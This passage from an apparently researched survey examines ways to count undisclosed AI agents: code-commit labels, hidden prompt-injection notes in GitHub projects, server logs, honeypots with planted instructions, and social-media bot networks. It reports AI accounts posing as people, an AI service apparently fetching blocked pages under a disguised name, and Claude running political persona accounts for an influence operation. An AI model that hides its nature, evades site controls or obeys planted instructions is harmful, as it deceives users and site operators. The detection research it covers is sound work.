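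In April 2025, the month the Zurich study became public, another team began a field experiment on Reddit without its subjects' consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) describe giving Reddit users awards worth a dollar each until January 2026. Some awards came from an account that called itself a bot. Others came from accounts posing as people, one of which described itself as a "longtime fan and lurker". The same software ran both kinds of account. Regardless of what the recipient had written, a short message praised their logic, empathy or morals, or said that the award was a lottery prize.

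The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing. Awards did not make people more active. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them slightly less active, but Oda and colleagues ran many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this could be chance. A clearer result was that recipients were significantly more likely to write back, usually with thanks, when the award seemed to come from a person, although a program sent those awards too.

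These accounts were automated and undisclosed, but they were not fully AI accounts because their messages were fixed sentences. Reddit shadow-banned two of the supposedly human accounts six months after the awards began and took no action against the others. The reason is unknown, as in the Zurich experiment.

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) tested an AI fact-checker on YouTube through an account that introduced itself as an AI agent. The account commented on videos about dieting and the "manosphere", and YouTube removed many of its first comments. The developers suspected that a spam filter had reacted to either the links or the disclosure that a bot was posting, but they could not tell which. Some comments drew likes and real debate, but one user replied only "CHATGPT", with laughing emojis. Reactions like that give operators a reason not to disclose that an account is run by AI,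 although a handful of comments can't show how common such reactions are.

Oda and colleagues had also considered posting comments written by GPT-4 alongside their awards. They gave up because the drafts were generic and repetitive, and they found it extremely difficult to get varied comments that could pass as human. The Zurich team had newer models, and its software discarded fifteen drafts for every one it kept. The team's success with r/ChangeMyView members may be due as much to that selection as to the quality of an average AI comment.

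## Counting AI agents in public code repositories

The Zurich experiment involved 34 accounts on one forum. Counts of AI agents in public code cover millions of projects, because anyone can download a public repository's full history. But the researchers doing the counting did not deploy the agents, so they can count only the traces that agents or their users left in that history.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports the largest count so far. Khosravani and Mockus searched World of Code, an index of more than 180 million repositories on GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and other sites, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They excluded copies of projects to avoid counting the same commit twice.

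### Four types of trace

Khosravani and Mockus sort agents by the traces they leave. The Replit figure in the table comes from the October 2025 snapshot and the others from December 2024.

| Type | Trace | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent commits from its own bot account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
| B | The commit message contains a standard line | Replit | 312,705 commits |
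| C | The author's name carries the tool's name | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| D ("silent") | The project contains a settings file for the agent | GitHub Copilot | A file in 92,276 projects |

Suppose an agent wrote kestrel44's correction to Tidetable. With a type A agent, the author of the commit would be the agent's own account. With type B, the author would be kestrel44, but the commit message would include a line such as "Generated by Replit". With type C, the author would appear as "kestrel44 (aider)". With type D, the commit would look like any other, and the only clue would be a file of instructions for the agent elsewhere in the repository.

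The first three types label individual commits, so anyone who reads the history can learn that an agent took part. A settings file shows only that somebody prepared the project for an agent, not which commits the agent wrote or whether it wrote any. Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits, and Cursor left none, although 28,909 projects had Cursor settings files. By contrast, the whole index contained only four Aider settings files, so a researcher who looked only for those would have missed nearly all of Aider's 355 users.

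### Two counts of Claude Code

For Claude Code, the result depends heavily on the method. Khosravani and Mockus first looked for commits from the agent's own account and found 28,154 in the October 2025 snapshot. Then they searched commit messages for two standard lines, one that names Claude as co-author and one that says the code was generated with Claude Code. This added about 822,000 commits, for a total of 850,157. (The published parts add up to 179 fewer, a negligible difference.)

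The bot account therefore made 3.3% of the total commits. Counting only bot accounts would rank Claude Code far behind Devin and Google's agent Jules, but the combined count ranks it second, behind GitHub Copilot's agent.

The April 2026 snapshot added 886,122 Claude Code commits in five months (about 177,000 a month), compared with 850,157 in the eight months before (about 106,000 a month). Some of the rise may reflect growth in the index itself. The bot account's share was again small, at 4.0%.

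Even the combined total leaves out every Claude Code commit that has neither the account name nor one of the standard lines. The settings files suggest there are many such commits. By April 2026, 21,078 projects contained a settings file for Claude, and 13,407 of them (63.6%) also had at least one commit with a Claude label. In the other 7,671, people may have used the agent without leaving a label, or added the file and never used the agent.

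Researchers can also miss a label because they don't know its wording. When Khosravani and Mockus searched the October 2025 snapshot for "Generated by Replit", they found four commits. After they added to the search a second line that Replit writes into its messages, they found 312,705. Other agents may also have standard lines that no one has searched for yet.

### What the hand labels test

Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of the search results by hand to find out how often the searches were wrong. They report 495 labels, although the published sample sizes add up to 485. The table shows precision, the share of results that were correct.

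| Trace | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Line in the commit message | 75% | 90.5% |
| Tag on the author's name | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Settings file | not tested | 92% |

One rule matched authors with the display name "Claude". All eight results in its October 2025 sample were wrong, apparently because they were people named Claude. That rule did not contribute to the count of 850,157.

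A total is a lower bound only if nearly everything in it is genuine, so the 75% figure for message lines matters. That figure is an average over several agents, and Khosravani and Mockus do not give a separate one for Claude Code, whose standard lines are fairly distinctive. If the average did apply, about 205,000 of the 850,157 commits would be wrongly attributed to Claude Code, but the remaining 645,000 would still be 23 times as many as the bot account shows. It is therefore safer to conclude that bot accounts reveal only a small part of Claude Code's activity than to rely on the exact total.

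Researchers can't tell from the labels how many agent commits the searches missed, because every labelled item was a search result. Labelling a sample of the other commits would help little, since an unmarked commit by an agent can look exactly like one by a person. To measure what share of agent commits the searches found, researchers would need independent evidence of who wrote each commit, such as logs from developers who had recorded each use of an agent.

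The labels also give some evidence of how much the agents did. Among 146 correctly identified commits with a message line, a person wrote 7 and named the agent as co-author. In the rest, the agent wrote or formatted the whole commit. But a person may have read the code before it was committed, and Khosravani and Mockus advise treating all of these commits as "agent-touched" rather than as the work of an agent acting alone.

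### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

AIDev, the collection of pull requests that Ghaleb used to study fingerprints, shows a very different mix of active agents. The table compares its pull requests, which run to July 2025, with the commits in the October 2025 snapshot.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
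| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The two numbers in a row are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and one pull request can contain many commits. The agents also rank very differently on the two counts. Codex has by far the most pull requests but almost no commits, while Claude Code has the fewest pull requests and the second most commits.

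Khosravani and Mockus attribute the missing Codex and Cursor commits to squash merging, which combines a pull request's commits into one, usually with a new message. If Ruth had squashed kestrel44's two commits and left out of the new message any line naming the agent, Tidetable's history would no longer show that an agent was involved. The pull request page might still show it, but a researcher who downloaded only the commits could not tell. Claude Code and Devin more often commit directly, so their labels stay in the commit history.

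For a fairer comparison, Khosravani and Mockus restricted their Claude Code count to AIDev's period. They found 7,102 repositories with labelled commits, while AIDev had 1,915 with labelled pull requests. The pull request count missed 79% of the repositories that the commit count found, so only about 1,490 appear in both. For Codex, however, the commit count found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 repositories.

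When two counts overlap, researchers can sometimes estimate how much both have missed. For the two Claude Code counts, this method gives a total of roughly 9,100 repositories (7,102 × 1,915 ÷ 1,490), but it requires the counts to be independent. They are not, because both rely mainly on lines in which Claude Code names itself. Projects without those lines are missing from both counts and from the estimate.

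Whether researchers count commits or pull requests also affects what kind of work agents appear to do. Devin leaves many of both. Among its pull requests with a standard label for the type of work, 45% add features and 27% fix bugs, compared with 21% and 46% among its commits.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* counts pull requests in a narrower group of 2,135 repositories, which belong to AI developers and to larger organisations with AI projects. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of the pull requests showed traceable AI use. The same search found no AI use in pull requests from early 2024, before coding agents were common, which suggests that it produces few false positives. The paper calls the 17% a minimum, because outsiders can learn that developers used AI on their own computers only if the developers say so, someone monitors the machines, or a detector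 recognises the code.

### Estimating AI use from the code itself

A detector that examines the code itself needs no label, so it can count AI code that people submit under their own names. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) presents one for Python functions, the self-contained blocks that make up most programs. The researchers collected about 4,000 functions written by people, including many from 2018, before AI could write useful code. One language model described each function in plain English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Because the human and AI functions did the same jobs, the detector was more likely to learn differences in style than in subject.

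The detector had an AUROC of 0.964 on functions outside its training data. Daniotti and colleagues then ran it on millions of functions and used a formula to adjust the share it flagged for false positives and false negatives. A moderator could use the same formula to estimate the share of AI comments on a forum.

The *Science* version of *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) covers more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States. *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, which led the study, dates the estimate to the end of 2024 and describes the functions as created "with the support of AI systems". That wording is more accurate because the detector cannot measure how much a person planned or edited.

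The estimates over time support the method. In the preprint by Daniotti and colleagues, the estimated share of AI-written code in the United States was about zero in 2020 and rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4. A gradual change in how people write code would probably not have caused jumps at those times.

The correction, however, assumes that the detector errs as often on real projects as on its test examples. The AI examples came from three OpenAI models that wrote each function in one attempt, whereas developers often edit what a model gives them. Orel and colleagues also found that code detectors can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of programs. If the false positive rate were off by several percentage points, the 29% would change noticeably, though it could hardly fall to zero.

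The main estimates measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Period | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosravani and Mockus | Share of commits with an agent's label, in projects with at least one such commit | March 2026 | 6.7% | Unlabelled AI code |
| *Comprehension Audits* | Share of pull requests with traceable AI use, in AI-related projects | Second quarter of 2026 | 17% | AI use that left no trace |
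| *Who is using AI to code?* | Share of Python functions by US developers that look AI-written | End of 2024 | 29% | Other languages, and who or what submitted the code |

The percentages cover different units, projects and dates, so subtracting one from another would not give the share of hidden AI code. The highest figure is also the oldest, an estimate for 2024 that does not depend on labels. By 2026, developers had far more agents to choose from, but counts based on labels were still well below that estimate.

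### Hidden requests that agents answer

Some projects try to make agents identify themselves. GitHub descriptions and comments can contain notes that people don't see when they read the page. Most agents receive the raw text, which includes these notes.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI. About 4.9 million contained hidden text of some kind. Two rounds of screening by language models, a check against projects' templates and a manual review left 2,281 findings in 435 repositories, or about 16 per million items. In two thirds of these findings, projects were passing messages to their own agents.

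Another 345 findings were defensive, meaning they restricted agents, asked them to identify themselves or set traps for them. Nakibly and Babo analysed the purpose of 313 of these, all from June to September 2026. Of the 313, 56% told agents to stay out of the part of a pull request meant for a person, such as the section in OpenHands projects where a human vouches for the testing. About 32% asked agents to identify themselves, and 4%, about a dozen, were traps.

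Projects that ask agents to identify themselves are usually open about the purpose. For example, fleetdm/fleet asks agents that fill in its pull request form to name their tool and model. Nakibly and Babo examined one pull request there and found that the agent had complied. Other projects set traps, which hide the reason for the request. The project opency/opency tells automated agents that it has "a special process" for them and asks them to add three robot emojis to the end of the title, where maintainers can see them.

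The robots are strong evidence that a language model read the request, because few people would add them unprompted. They aren't proof, because projects often put guidance in notes that are hidden on the finished page but visible to anyone filling in the form, and a person may add the robots as a joke. The robots also don't show who wrote the code. A developer might write every line by hand and ask an agent only to fill in the form, or might read and approve everything the agent produces.

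A title without robots is much weaker evidence. An agent may have ignored the note or never received it, or its operator may have edited the title. Nakibly and Babo did not measure how often agents obey such requests, so the test's sensitivity is unknown. Suppose that half of all agents add the robots, that one person in a thousand does so as a joke, and that agents submit 5% of a project's pull requests. A title with robots would then have about a 96% chance of coming from an agent. Without robots, the chance would fall only from 5% to about 2.6%.

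These defences are still uncommon. Three groups of projects, OpenHands, PostHog and Vexa, account for 69% of the defensive findings from June to September. But agents encounter such notes more often than the 345 findings suggest. GitHub copies a project's template into each new pull request, and Nakibly and Babo removed 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from templates, because the submitter had not written that text. Some of those templates probably contained defensive notes.

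A project that uses such a request can count the agents that answer it. Like a count based on commit labels, this is a lower bound, and it includes only agents that identify themselves when asked.

### Who submits the unlabelled code

Most unlabelled AI code probably comes from people who use AI tools under their own names. The strongest evidence is that AI was already writing an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States at the end of 2024, before Claude Code and Codex came out. Khosravani and Mockus searched the December 2024 snapshot for those two agents and found nothing. The agents they could identify made about 75,000 commits that month across all languages and countries. Developers most likely copied code from chatbots or accepted suggestions in their editors, then committed the result themselves.

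Account age also suggests that AI-written code can come from accounts run by people. In the preprint by Daniotti and colleagues, programmers new to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, and those who had been there longest used it for 28%. Nearly all of the oldest accounts must belong to people, because they existed long before any AI agent could have opened them. Given the newcomers' higher share, maintainers who receive AI-looking code from a new account may well be dealing with a beginner who relies heavily on a chatbot.

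Of these counts, one in *Comprehension Audits* comes closest to measuring autonomy. It covers 42 accounts that each had at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. By 2026, someone other than the author had reviewed fewer than 30% of this group's pull requests, compared with about 80% of ordinary ones without detected AI use. Such volume suggests automation, but the paper selected the accounts by their output, not by signs of AI. The operators may also have read the code before submitting it, even when no one else reviewed it.

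These counts therefore mostly measure missing labels. They can't show how many autonomous accounts pose as people, or rule out that any do, because an agent that left no trace would be counted as a human developer. If kestrel44 were such an agent, Khosravani and Mockus would have recorded its commits as a person's. Daniotti and colleagues' detector would probably have skipped kestrel44's fix, because it examines a function only if more than 80% of the lines have changed, and the fix changed two lines.

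## Measuring automated browsing and downloads

Code that an agent contributes is public, even if nothing labels it as an agent's work, but an agent that only reads a page or downloads a file leaves an entry in a private server log. Most estimates of automated reading therefore come from companies that handle traffic for many websites, several of which sell tools for blocking bots or charging them for access.

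### What a log entry shows

When someone asks a chatbot about tomato blight, the chatbot may open a thread on a gardening forum. The forum's log records the network address and whatever name the program gives, plus an account if the forum requires a login.

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested what such visits look like. From September to November 2026, they asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on two websites they ran. A tag in each web address let them match page requests in their logs to the company whose model they had asked.

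| Company | Name the program gave | Requests per question (median) | Network addresses | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | 235 | 1 |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| xAI | Safari or Chrome on a Mac | 6 | 7,774 | about 1,260 |

Without the tags, one question to xAI's model would look like visits from about six Mac users in different places. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of xAI's requests by hand and traced 62 to internet or phone providers and 38 to hosting companies.

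The number of requests can also understate how many people an agent serves. All three companies kept copies of pages and used them to answer other customers' questions. OpenAI's copies lasted about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI sometimes gave outdated answers for a day or more. If a hundred people ask OpenAI's model about the blight thread within half an hour, the forum may log only one visit.

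### An agent in an ordinary browser

Some agents operate a browser on the user's computer, so their visits carry the user's home IP address, the browser's usual name and perhaps the user's login. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) describes Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI search company Perplexity, as working this way. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge AI companies for access, so it benefits if publishers worry about such visits.

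A website can learn more by adding a script to its pages that reports how a visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) did this on a test site where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked a flight, shopped and wrote a forum post. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved continuously. Several agents pasted or inserted whole blocks of text, and those that pressed keys typed much faster and more evenly than the students.

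A classifier trained on this behaviour told the seven agents and the students apart almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. With only technical details of the browser, such as screen size and fonts, the score was 0.82. When Wang and colleagues tested the behavioural classifier on a task it had not been trained on, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Combining behaviour with browser details raised the scores on unfamiliar tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97, but the agents in those tests ran on the same few systems as in training, and visitors to a real forum would use many more.

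These results distinguish agents from students but not from older automation, because the experiment included no ordinary scripts. One of the agents, Skyvern, controls its browser through Playwright, a tool that programmers also use for scripts without AI.

The method also works only if the visitor runs the page's script and stays for a while. None of the three programs that Chen and colleagues tested ran page scripts. Real Safari and Chrome browsers normally do, so the difference could help a forum notice xAI's visits, but without the script there are no mouse movements to study. Downloading a file with a command also produces no mouse movements.

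### How much traffic is automated

Two companies that sell protection against bots publish widely cited estimates. Cloudflare, which relays and filters traffic for many websites, reported that 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026 were automated, according to *terms.txt* (2026). Imperva put the automated share at 51% in 2024 and above 53% in 2025. Imperva's figures also include requests that programs send to one another through programming interfaces, so the difference between the two companies' figures doesn't show growth in automated traffic. None of these figures isolates AI agents, and all of them describe the companies' own customers rather than the whole web.

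Estimates of AI traffic combine several kinds of visitor. A declared crawler names itself and collects pages in bulk, for example to train a model or build a search index. An undeclared crawler also collects pages in bulk, but under another name. A fetcher opens a page because a user has just asked a question, and a browsing agent may also click and type there. Site operators can fairly easily count the visitors that name themselves, but they have to infer the rest, and they may well count an agent in its user's own browser as human.

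Network operators report different figures even for declared traffic. *terms.txt* reports that training accounted for 79% of requests from the AI crawlers that Cloudflare classified in July 2025 and search for 17%, leaving 4% for everything else, including fetching for users. Chen and colleagues report that Fastly, another network operator, found at about the same time that fetching for users made up roughly a fifth of AI bot traffic. The two companies serve different websites and may classify the same program differently. Both shares are also likely to be out of date, because fetching for users grew more than fifteenfold on Cloudflare's network during 2025.

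Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare as reporting that 38.7% of the top million websites received AI bot traffic in 2024, but later write that 38.7% of web traffic came from AI bots. The first version is much more plausible, because they also report that AI bots accounted for 8.7% of page traffic in 2025.

The share can be far higher for a single site. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) examined 20 days of logs from the Community Science Institute, which publishes water quality data for New York State. It attributes 80–95% of the traffic to AI crawlers and bots, because visits came from all over the world at regular intervals. This pattern is good evidence of automation, since few people abroad need local water data, but it is weaker evidence of AI, because older programs that copy websites can produce it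 too.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (August 2025), Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its visits. Cloudflare sells bot blocking and had introduced new controls on AI crawlers about a month earlier.

Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had blocked it. To test this, Corral and colleagues bought new domains that no search engine had indexed. They barred all bots in each site's robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may read, and blocked Perplexity's two declared programs. Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' contents when asked. When the declared program was blocked, they saw visits labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac, from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published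 range. Across Cloudflare's network, they attributed 20–25 million requests a day to Perplexity's declared program and another 3–6 million to the disguised one.

Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* (2025) that its assistant is not crawling when it opens a page to answer a user's question, because a crawler collects millions of pages whether or not anybody wants them. It compared its practice to that of Google, which also exempts user-requested fetches from robots.txt. It also said Cloudflare had confused it with BrowserBase, a company that rents out browsers running on its servers. By its own account, Perplexity sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, at most 1.5% of the traffic in question.

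The test on new websites is good evidence that Perplexity, or a service working for it, fetched blocked pages under another name. Nobody else had an obvious way to find those pages, and Perplexity admits to using BrowserBase occasionally. The daily total is much less certain. Cloudflare identified the disguised program using machine learning and network signals that it did not describe in detail, so outsiders can't check how many of the requests came from Perplexity's users. Cloudflare could plausibly have confused another company's traffic with Perplexity's, because many AI developers can use BrowserBase. TollBit (2025) lists it among services whose rented browsers look to publishers like ordinary human visitors.

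The disagreement over the word "crawler" goes back at least to 2024, when *Crawlers And Agents And Bots, Oh My* (Kozak, 2024) suggested clarifying which programs the robots.txt standard covers. Perplexity's comparison with a browser is strongest if the page serves only the person who asked, and Perplexity says it does not store what it fetches. The comparison is weaker for three other companies where Chen and colleagues found shared copies, because a fetch for one user also supplies answers to others.

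Corral and colleagues cited OpenAI as an example of good behaviour. In their test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped when the file barred it. In late 2026, Chen and colleagues never saw OpenAI's fetcher request the file, and OpenAI now states that robots.txt rules may not apply to visits started by a person. The newer tests used OpenAI's API and websites that allowed every bot, so they don't directly show how the fetcher would have responded to a ban. But OpenAI's stated position is now close to the one for which Cloudflare criticised Perplexity.

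### What one download means

PyPI and npm distribute software packages for Python and JavaScript, and Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Their download counts measure requests for files, not people. On PyPI and npm, each delivery of a package file adds to the total, even if the same machine has fetched that file before. A model on Hugging Face may consist of dozens of files, so the site counts requests for only certain ones, typically a settings file. A program that only checks whether that file has changed can add a download without copying the model.

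Suppose Ruth publishes a package called Tidetable on PyPI, and a harbour office's server reinstalls it for each of the 40 automatic tests it runs a day. Someone's single decision to set this up produces 1,200 downloads in a 30-day month. A teacher who downloads Tidetable once and copies it to 30 laptops adds only one download.

Some automated downloads are identifiable. Pip, the usual installer for Python packages, reports when it seems to be running on a server that builds or tests software, and programs that copy the whole package collection often give their own names. Counting these requests gives a lower bound on the automated share of downloads, because other automated installations look like a person typing a command.

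Even a perfect count of automated downloads would not show which packages AI agents chose themselves. One agent may install the Tidetable package because its user asked for it by name, while another picks it from five similar packages. A third may never evaluate Tidetable but install it because a weather program needs it. If all three run pip, PyPI receives the same kind of request from each. To learn why an agent installed the package, a researcher would need the agent's log or an explanation from its operator.

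### Decoys for AI agents

A honeypot is a server set up to attract intruders and record what they do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research built to find AI agents among the intruders. It imitated a poorly protected server that accepts typed commands over the internet. Reworr and Volkov spread it over ten network addresses, gave it names that suggested sensitive government work and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

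The honeypot's login message, files and replies to commands contained instructions addressed to a language model. One mentioned a secret command that required the name of the first US president. An ordinary script would ignore this, but a person could also answer it, so the honeypot also measured how quickly visitors replied. In trials, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read and type. Reworr and Volkov called a visitor a potential AI agent if it followed the planted instructions, and a confirmed one if it also replied quickly.

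Speed alone would not have separated AI agents from ordinary attack scripts, most of which also responded in under 1.7 seconds. A speed cutoff may also exclude real agents. One visitor followed the instructions but often took more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov thought this was probably a person, though a slower model could have produced the same delays.

In about three months, the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents. By December 2025, according to Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* dashboard, the totals had risen to 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The count of 14 may be too high, because the dashboard's list of origins shows 14 attempts from only seven addresses, and a single agent could have made several of them.

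Based on early results, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the project's own summary, estimates that AI accounted for about 0.0001% of attacks. This figure counts attempts rather than attackers. One address made 156,368 attempts, so a few busy scripts can make the AI share very small even if many agents each try once.

The honeypot must also have missed some agents. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out that developers increasingly train models to reject planted instructions. This may be one reason why the second half of the attempts produced only six more potential agents, although agents improved a great deal in 2025. If only one agent in a hundred obeyed the instructions, the honeypot would have received about 1,400 attempts by agents, still less than 0.01% of the total. Agents can also recognise a decoy and leave. In one experiment Pasquini and colleagues cite,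 an AI hacking tool identified 97% of honeypots when its instructions listed the signs to look for, and 19% without that list.

Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that don't depend on the agent's obedience. One imitates a service that releases passwords only after the visitor names its model and explains in writing what it is doing. A classifier then compares the wording with texts from known models. Using both the stated name and the wording, the system identified the right model among 15 at least 90% of the time. Agents told to give a false name still wrote in ways that helped identify them. But every visitor in these tests was an AI agent, so the results don't show how often the system would mistake a person for one, or how many agents are on the open internet.

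The honeypot's low count can't be used to estimate how many AI agents visit the gardening forum, because the two attract different visitors. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a fake server, and most of its visitors are scripts that try huge numbers of addresses. The forum attracts people looking for help with sick tomato plants, and assistants that fetch pages for them and never try to break in. AI agents could be far more common than one in a million among the forum's visitors without affecting Palisade's figures. A decoy for intruders also doesn't test whether an agent has joined the forum and started posting.

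## AI accounts observed on social platforms

Posts are public, unlike page visits, so researchers can look for AI accounts without seeing a platform's logs. Some search for accounts that accidentally reveal they are AI, and others run detectors over millions of posts. Companies that develop language models can also look for evidence in the instructions that operators send.

### Accounts that gave themselves away

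In early 2023, ChatGPT often refused requests with a standard message that called it an AI language model. A program that posted ChatGPT's output without anyone checking it would post the refusals too. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter (now X) for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found it in 12,226 tweets posted by 9,112 accounts between October 2022 and April 2023.

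Most of these accounts probably belonged to people. Yang and Menczer examined 100 of them and judged that 76 were people sharing ChatGPT's answers and the other 24 were bots. Some of the bots linked to the same three websites, which were made to look like news outlets. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of these sites and named the network "fox8" after one of them.

The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many posted selfies taken from other people's pages. They were easier to recognise as a group than individually. Each followed about 13 others in the network on average, and this number varied far less than among real users. Two fox8 accounts were about twelve times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group.

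The search could find only careless operators, since those who checked the output before posting it would have removed any refusals. It probably also missed part of the fox8 network. All 1,140 identified fox8 accounts had posted the phrase, since the comparison group was the other 7,972 accounts that had posted it. The fox8 accounts had posted about 150 tweets each, and on average only about one of those revealed the use of AI. At that rate, other accounts in the network may never have posted such a tweet.

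The giveaway posts also overrepresent requests for harmful or hateful content, because ChatGPT would seldom have refused to write cheerful remarks about cryptocurrency. About 81% of the posts were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, and another 12% came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking up a tweet.

Detectors available at the time did not reliably identify AI accounts. Botometer, a tool for spotting Twitter bots that predated ChatGPT, recognised almost none of the fox8 accounts, and GPTZero rated their tweets as very unlikely to be AI-written. OpenAI's detector did better when Yang and Menczer averaged its scores over each account's tweets, with an F1 of 0.84 on equal numbers of bots and people. But the same method flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 accounts with the highest scores and found only a few that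 looked suspicious. Some had scored highly because they had posted little more than "thank you" or "amen".

Yang and Menczer called the fox8 botnet "likely the tip of the iceberg" and expected later bots to stop posting refusals. That is plausible, but a search for posts that accidentally reveal bots can't show how many others there are.

### What model developers see

A model's developer can look for undisclosed AI accounts by examining the prompts its customers send, without waiting for an account to reveal itself by mistake. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes two networks that each posted comments on a single platform, including one that commented on Rwanda's election. The report also lists a Russian "troll" as a hoax, so investigators can identify false alarms this way too.

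Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 social media accounts with political personas for its clients. Claude decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. It also wrote replies in each persona's voice and native language, and prompts for two image generators, according to The Hacker News (2025). The fox8 accounts, by contrast, seem to have used ChatGPT only to write text and to have followed fixed rules for when to act.

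The service ran at least four campaigns before Anthropic banned it. ChannelE2E's *Anthropic Flags AI-Driven Influence and Cybercrime Operations* (2025) reports that the messages suited the interests of the United Arab Emirates, Iran, Kenya and some European countries. Anthropic considered the activity consistent with state-backed campaigns but had not confirmed a link to any government.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users on X and Facebook, according to GBHackers' *Claude AI Abused in Influence-as-a-Service Operations and Campaigns* (2025). With just over 100 accounts, that would be a few hundred people per account. But liking someone's post can count as engagement, so this figure doesn't show how many people replied or changed their minds.

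Claude's role in choosing what to do is good evidence of autonomy, although a person could have reviewed its choices before the software carried them out.

The published cases leave out models run on private machines, which developers can't see, and cases that developers chose not to publish. A rise in published cases could mean only that developers were looking harder.

### Estimating the share of AI text

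Detectors can cover far more posts, but they reveal much less about who is behind them. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested text from Medium, Quora and Reddit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) and *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) cover only Reddit. Pangram analysed posts seen by users of its browser extension, as 404 Media reported in *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*. Another detection company, Originality.ai, published a *LinkedIn AI Content Study*.

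| Source | Sample | Detector | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | About 2.4 million Medium posts, Quora answers and Reddit comments, 2022 to 2024 | Their own, trained partly on social media text | None, but they measured false positive rates of 1.4% to 1.8% | By 2024: Medium 37%, Quora 39%, Reddit 2.5% |
| La Cava and colleagues | 9 million long Reddit comments from 51 communities, 2022 to 2024 | Fast-DetectGPT | None, but a very strict threshold | Marginal overall, with monthly peaks of up to 8.5% in single communities |
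| Ibrahim and Zaki | 274,411 Reddit posts, 2021–22 and 2024–25 | Fast-DetectGPT | Comparison with hobby communities | AI share rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities |
| Pangram, via 404 Media | About 1 million posts on five sites, April to June 2026 | Pangram 3.3 | None; the company claims a false positive rate of 0.01% | 3% to 41% fully AI, depending on site and length |
| *LinkedIn AI Content Study* | 5,000 LinkedIn posts on nine topics, July 2026 | Originality.ai | None: the result is the share flagged | 81% "Likely AI" |

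On Reddit, the share of comments flagged as AI-written is low enough for false positives to matter. Sun and colleagues' detector flagged 2.45% of comments in the final month, but it also wrongly flagged 1.70% of human-written ones. Correcting for these false positives leaves about 0.8%, assuming the detector caught nearly all AI text. The same correction barely changes the results for Medium and Quora.

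La Cava and colleagues avoided many false positives by using a strict threshold and considering only comments of at least 250 tokens. The length requirement excluded more than three quarters of the comments, so their result provides little evidence about ordinary short replies. The highest peak in the share of comments flagged as AI-generated was 8.46%, on r/teenagers in February 2023. They describe AI use there as consistently high over the study period, which began eleven months before ChatGPT's release. If this includes those early months, some of the flags are probably mistakes, perhaps on jokes that members copy and repost. Debate communities had the lowest shares, and r/politics never exceeded 1.28%. The Zurich experiment's accounts supplied only about 0.2% of the posts on r/ChangeMyView, so they would barely have affected such a count.

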